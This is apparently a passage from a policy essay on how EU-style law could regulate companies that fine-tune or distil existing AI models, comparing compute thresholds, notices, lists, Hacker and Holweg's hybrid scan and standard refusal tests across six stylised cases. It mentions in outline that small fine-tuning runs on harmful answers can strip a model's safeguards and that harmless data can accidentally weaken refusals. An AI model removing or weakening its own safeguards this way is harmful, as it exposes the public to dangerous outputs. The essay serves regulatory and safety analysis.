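Suppose 1,000 modifiers each test one model, 100 of the models are dangerous, and the test detects 80% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It flags 80 dangerous models and 45 harmless ones. Specialists then have 125 models to examine instead of 1,000, but the test has missed 20 dangerous ones.

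A threshold based on the amount of training would have to be very low, because training on ten harmful examples was once enough to remove a model's guardrails. The threshold could instead be based on the number of customers or downloads. These are poor measures of danger, but the threshold only has to determine which modifiers should run a cheap test.

Someone also has to choose the questions. If modifiers choose them, some will pick questions their models pass. If the regulator publishes a fixed set, modifiers can train on it. The regulator could instead publish most of the questions and keep the rest for spot checks.

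### Notices and lists

Modifiers below the numerical threshold could also acquire duties when they receive written notice of a specific danger. Hacker and Holweg describe a similar rule for search engines in Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice held in 2013 that Google had to act once it learned that its autocomplete suggestions were violating someone's rights. They think the same reasoning should apply to people who fine-tune models.

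Williams and colleagues recommend that an original developer that serves customers through an API notify modifiers whose changes seem to have increased risk. Such a developer is well placed to send these notices, but it may also compete with the modifiers, so duties should probably begin only after the regulator has confirmed the notice, even though that takes longer.

The law could list the modifications that trigger regulation, such as training a model on specified kinds of data or deliberately changing its safeguards. Modifiers know what they trained on, so they can apply the list before release without testing anything. The EU already controls the sale of certain chemicals that people can use to make explosives, such as ammonium nitrate. But ammonium nitrate is easy to define, whereas Williams and colleagues doubt that anyone can always separate data about biological weapons from ordinary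 biology. They also warn that if a law lists only some techniques, people may develop others. And a list, like red flags, would miss accidents caused by harmless data.

### Hacker and Holweg's hybrid test

The most developed combination is the "compute and consequence scanning" test that Hacker and Holweg proposed in response to the AI Office's draft guidelines. Meeting either of its two elements makes the modifier a provider unless there is extensive evidence to the contrary.

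The compute element is the one-third threshold. They accept that it may look too high, but think a high number is justifiable if the law always combines it with a second test.

The risk element is a consequence scan, in which the modifier assesses how the change could affect everyone with a stake in it. The idea comes from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rank possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. If the scan points to major risks, the modifier becomes a provider no matter how little compute it used.

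The scan also applies to changes that involve no training. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would normally raise no concern, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency might. Their main classifications are:

| Modification | Result |
|---|---|
| New standing instructions, or a connection to ordinary documents | Generally insubstantial |
| Light fine-tuning | Insubstantial unless the scan finds a major risk |
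| Fine-tuning on biased or risky data | Substantial |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | Substantial |
| Changing the weights to disable safeguards | Substantial |
| Distillation | A new model, with full duties |

Hacker and Holweg would also soften the consequences. Under the current rules for models, a modifier has either a provider's duties or none. Hacker and Holweg would instead require anyone who makes a substantial change to evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change. Anyone who makes a minor change would only have to do the scan, document it and follow ordinary liability law.

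Small firms that mainly customise existing models would get further relief. They could rely on the scan, follow an established code of conduct and fill in documentation templates, though they would remain liable for any harm, like everyone else. This is sensible for the hospital firm, but the relief depends on company size, and a small company can make a very dangerous model.

The test has a clear advantage over compute alone because it covers someone who removes safeguards with little compute. But it is hard to decide what counts as a major risk. Hacker and Holweg would treat fine-tuning on news reports as substantial if the model might then falsely accuse real people of crimes, which could bring many ordinary firms under regulation. They would usually exclude a maintenance assistant that retrieves outdated manuals, even though its errors could kill a worker, because liability law already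 gives its maker a reason to be careful. A small firm would therefore have to judge both how serious a risk is and whether another law deals with it adequately.

A scan is also poor at detecting accidental weakening of a model's refusals, because it starts from the data and the intended use. Hacker and Holweg suggest that general industrial data is usually innocuous, but Cao and colleagues found that harmless data often weakens refusals, and a modifier can detect this reliably only by testing the model. If the scan has to include a test, it loses much of its cost advantage.

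### Six cases

The six cases below are stylised. Every modifier supplies its model to others, and the law already regulates every original model. Each original was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the one-third threshold is 5 trillion tokens. Each original answers 2% of harmful requests.

| Case | Training | Effect on the model | What the modifier knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 20 million tokens of anonymised notes | Still answers 2% | No sign of danger |
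| Deliberate weakening | 500,000 tokens of harmful answers | Answers 90% | It intended the result |
| Accidental weakening | 5 million tokens of customer-service examples | Answers 40% | No sign of danger, and it ran no test |
| Coding run | 10 trillion tokens of code | Still answers 2%, but much better at hacking | Its engineers saw the improvement |
| Distillation | 10 billion tokens written by a stronger model | Still answers 2%, but much better at dangerous biology | It had read a report on the stronger model's abilities in biology |
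| Two affiliates | 3 trillion tokens each of scientific text, one after the other | Answers 8% after the first run and 14% after the second | Both knew that the text included detailed work on toxins |

The results also depend on how the law words each test:

- The quantity test covers a company that itself uses more than a third of the original compute. It counts affiliates separately and ignores the compute used to train or run the stronger model in distillation.
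- The knowledge test covers a company with facts from which a reasonable person would infer danger. It does not require anyone to look for such facts.
- The change test covers a model that answers at least 10 percentage points more harmful requests than the original, or has become much better at a dangerous task. Someone measures both accurately.
- The hybrid is Hacker and Holweg's. The company does the scan honestly, but on paper, without testing the model.
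- The test-first design requires anyone who trains on more than 100,000 tokens to put a standard set of harmful requests to the model. Further duties follow if it answers at least 10 points more of them than the original. All companies run the test, and it gives accurate results.

| Case | Quantity | Knowledge | Change | Hybrid | Test-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | No | No | No | Probably not | Test only |
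| Deliberate weakening | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accidental weakening | No | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Coding run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Test only |
| Distillation | No | Probably | Yes | Yes | Test only |
| Two affiliates | No | Both | Second only | Both | Second only |

**The clinic** has not changed the model's refusals or its dangerous abilities, and it is far below the compute threshold. The hybrid result is less certain because medical notes, like news reports, are about real people. That result assumes the clinic has removed names and other identifying details well enough for the scan to find no major risk.

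**Deliberate weakening** uses one ten-millionth of the threshold compute, so it falls below the compute threshold. Every other test covers it, because the modifier intended the change, the purpose is evident from the data, and the model fails the standard test.

Testing a modified model can reveal that its safeguards were accidentally weakened. Tests of what people can see in advance miss this, because the company has no reason to be suspicious and its customer-service examples look harmless in a scan.

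**The coding run** is twice the threshold, and the engineers know about the new hacking ability. The AI Office's draft gave coding models as an example of models too narrow to be general-purpose. Hacker and Holweg disagree because people write code for everything from banks to medical devices, so they would cover this model. The test-first design misses the danger because the standard test measures refusals rather than hacking skill. If the company had instead trained on 10 trillion tokens of harmless South Asian text, the quantity test would still cover the model. So would the hybrid, unless the company produced extensive evidence that the model was safe.

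The **distillation** case falls at one 500th of the threshold. The company has reason to expect some of the stronger model's biology ability to carry over, though a court might want a more specific warning. Hacker and Holweg treat the result as a new model without requiring a scan. The standard test again fails to detect the new ability.

**The affiliates** each add 20% of the original compute, which is below the threshold, but their combined 40% exceeds it. The scan covers both because of the toxin data. The change and test-first columns compare each version with the first model, so only the second affiliate exceeds the 10-point limit. If each affiliate compared its model with the version it had received, neither would exceed the limit. Williams and colleagues suggest making the company with ultimate economic control responsible, which would make the parent responsible for both runs. EU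 practice could reach a similar result. The law firm Freshfields notes that the provider of a jointly developed model is typically the coordinator, but may be the consortium itself.

The change test looks best in the table mainly because its measurements are assumed to be free and accurate. Together, the hybrid and the test-first design cover all five dangerous projects. A law could combine them by requiring nearly everyone to run the standard test and adding a scan and a compute threshold for dangers the test cannot detect, but it would be the most complicated law of all.

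### Are combined tests too hard to follow?

Such a law would be harder to understand in full than a single number, but most modifiers would not need to read all of it if the questions came in the right order. The hospital firm could first check whether it used more than a third of the original compute, then whether it used any listed data or tried to change the safeguards. It could answer both questions in minutes, and only the standard test would take much work.

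Other industries already sort changes in a similar way. Williams and colleagues describe how a drug company in the EU or the UK can make minor changes to a licensed medicine by notifying the regulator, but needs approval for major ones. Aviation authorities also separate minor changes to an aircraft from major ones. These examples show that graded rules can work, but drug companies and aircraft makers employ people whose job is to understand the rules.

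Small modifiers may also test badly, for example by misreading automatic grading or by testing only in English when the damage is in Korean. A standard test with fixed software would prevent some of these mistakes. A pass would still be weak evidence of safety, so the law should not treat it as permanent protection. A modifier that later received a confirmed notice of danger would have to act on it.

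### Could original developers or hosts do the work?

Hacker and Holweg cite the economic principle that the law should place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For risks already present in the original model, that is usually its developer, because then one company has to act instead of many.

Williams and colleagues suggest that the law could also reduce the risk from later changes by requiring original developers to check who their customers are, watch for dangerous fine-tuning, and block or examine any modification that uses more than, for example, 10% of the original compute. Developers could also leave a safety margin in their own assessments to allow for likely modifications. For closed models, these duties might replace most duties on small modifiers.

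These measures also have drawbacks. An original developer that answers for its customers' changes may forbid useful modifications or keep records of customers' conversations for long periods. It would also gain more power over firms that depend on it. Most of these measures are impractical for open-weight models.

A model host may be able to do more. Hacker and Holweg want hosting services to have duties similar to those of online platforms, including providing ways for people to report harmful models. A host could also run the standard test on each upload. If 200 small derivatives of Qwen arrive each day and each needs eight minutes on one chip at $2.50 an hour, the computing costs about $67 a day. Larger models would cost more to test, and staff would have to review disputed results.

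Hosts never see models that companies keep on their own servers, and a modifier who fails the test can upload the model elsewhere. Testing by hosts would therefore work best for catching accidental weakening, since a firm that doesn't know it has weakened its model has no reason to avoid the test.

### Moving from principles to rules

Legislators do not have to get the details right at the start. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles for the developers of the most advanced models, closely supervising how developers apply them, and building the regulator's expertise. The requirements should then become more specific as good practice emerges, though some, such as what information developers must report, can be specific from the beginning.

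For a combined trigger, the statute could cover modifications that make a model substantially more dangerous, and the regulator could set the compute threshold, the list of data and the standard test. The statute would need to give the regulator that power expressly, or a court might strike the numbers down, as one did with the 20% line for American power plants. Hacker and Holweg would prefer the European Commission to clarify the position of modifiers in a delegated act, which is binding, and to use guidance only if that is not possible.

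A regulator could use test results to gradually replace judgement with rules. Suppose 300 models trained on a particular kind of data all passed a reliable test. If they were a representative sample, the regulator could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such models would fail, and it could exempt that kind of data. If many failed, it could publish a warning and keep the duty to test. It would need to repeat the tests for new models, since the same data can affect different models very differently.

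The recommendation to start with principles does not easily apply to small modifiers. Schuett and colleagues assume that the companies they discuss can handle legal uncertainty because there are few of them and they are worth billions. They accept that relying more on rules might be better if this assumption is wrong, and it is plainly wrong for a firm of twenty people. A law could instead give small modifiers a simple rule from the start, and apply broad principles only to the few companies that make very large or deliberately dangerous changes.

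Regulation can also become less specific over time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules for power plants, but from the 1990s they moved towards principles because the rules were burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators at first knew more than the industry, while AI regulators know less. A regulator that learns mostly from the companies it supervises may struggle to tell when a rule has stopped working, so a law that adds rules over time should also require the regulator to review them and remove the ones that fail.
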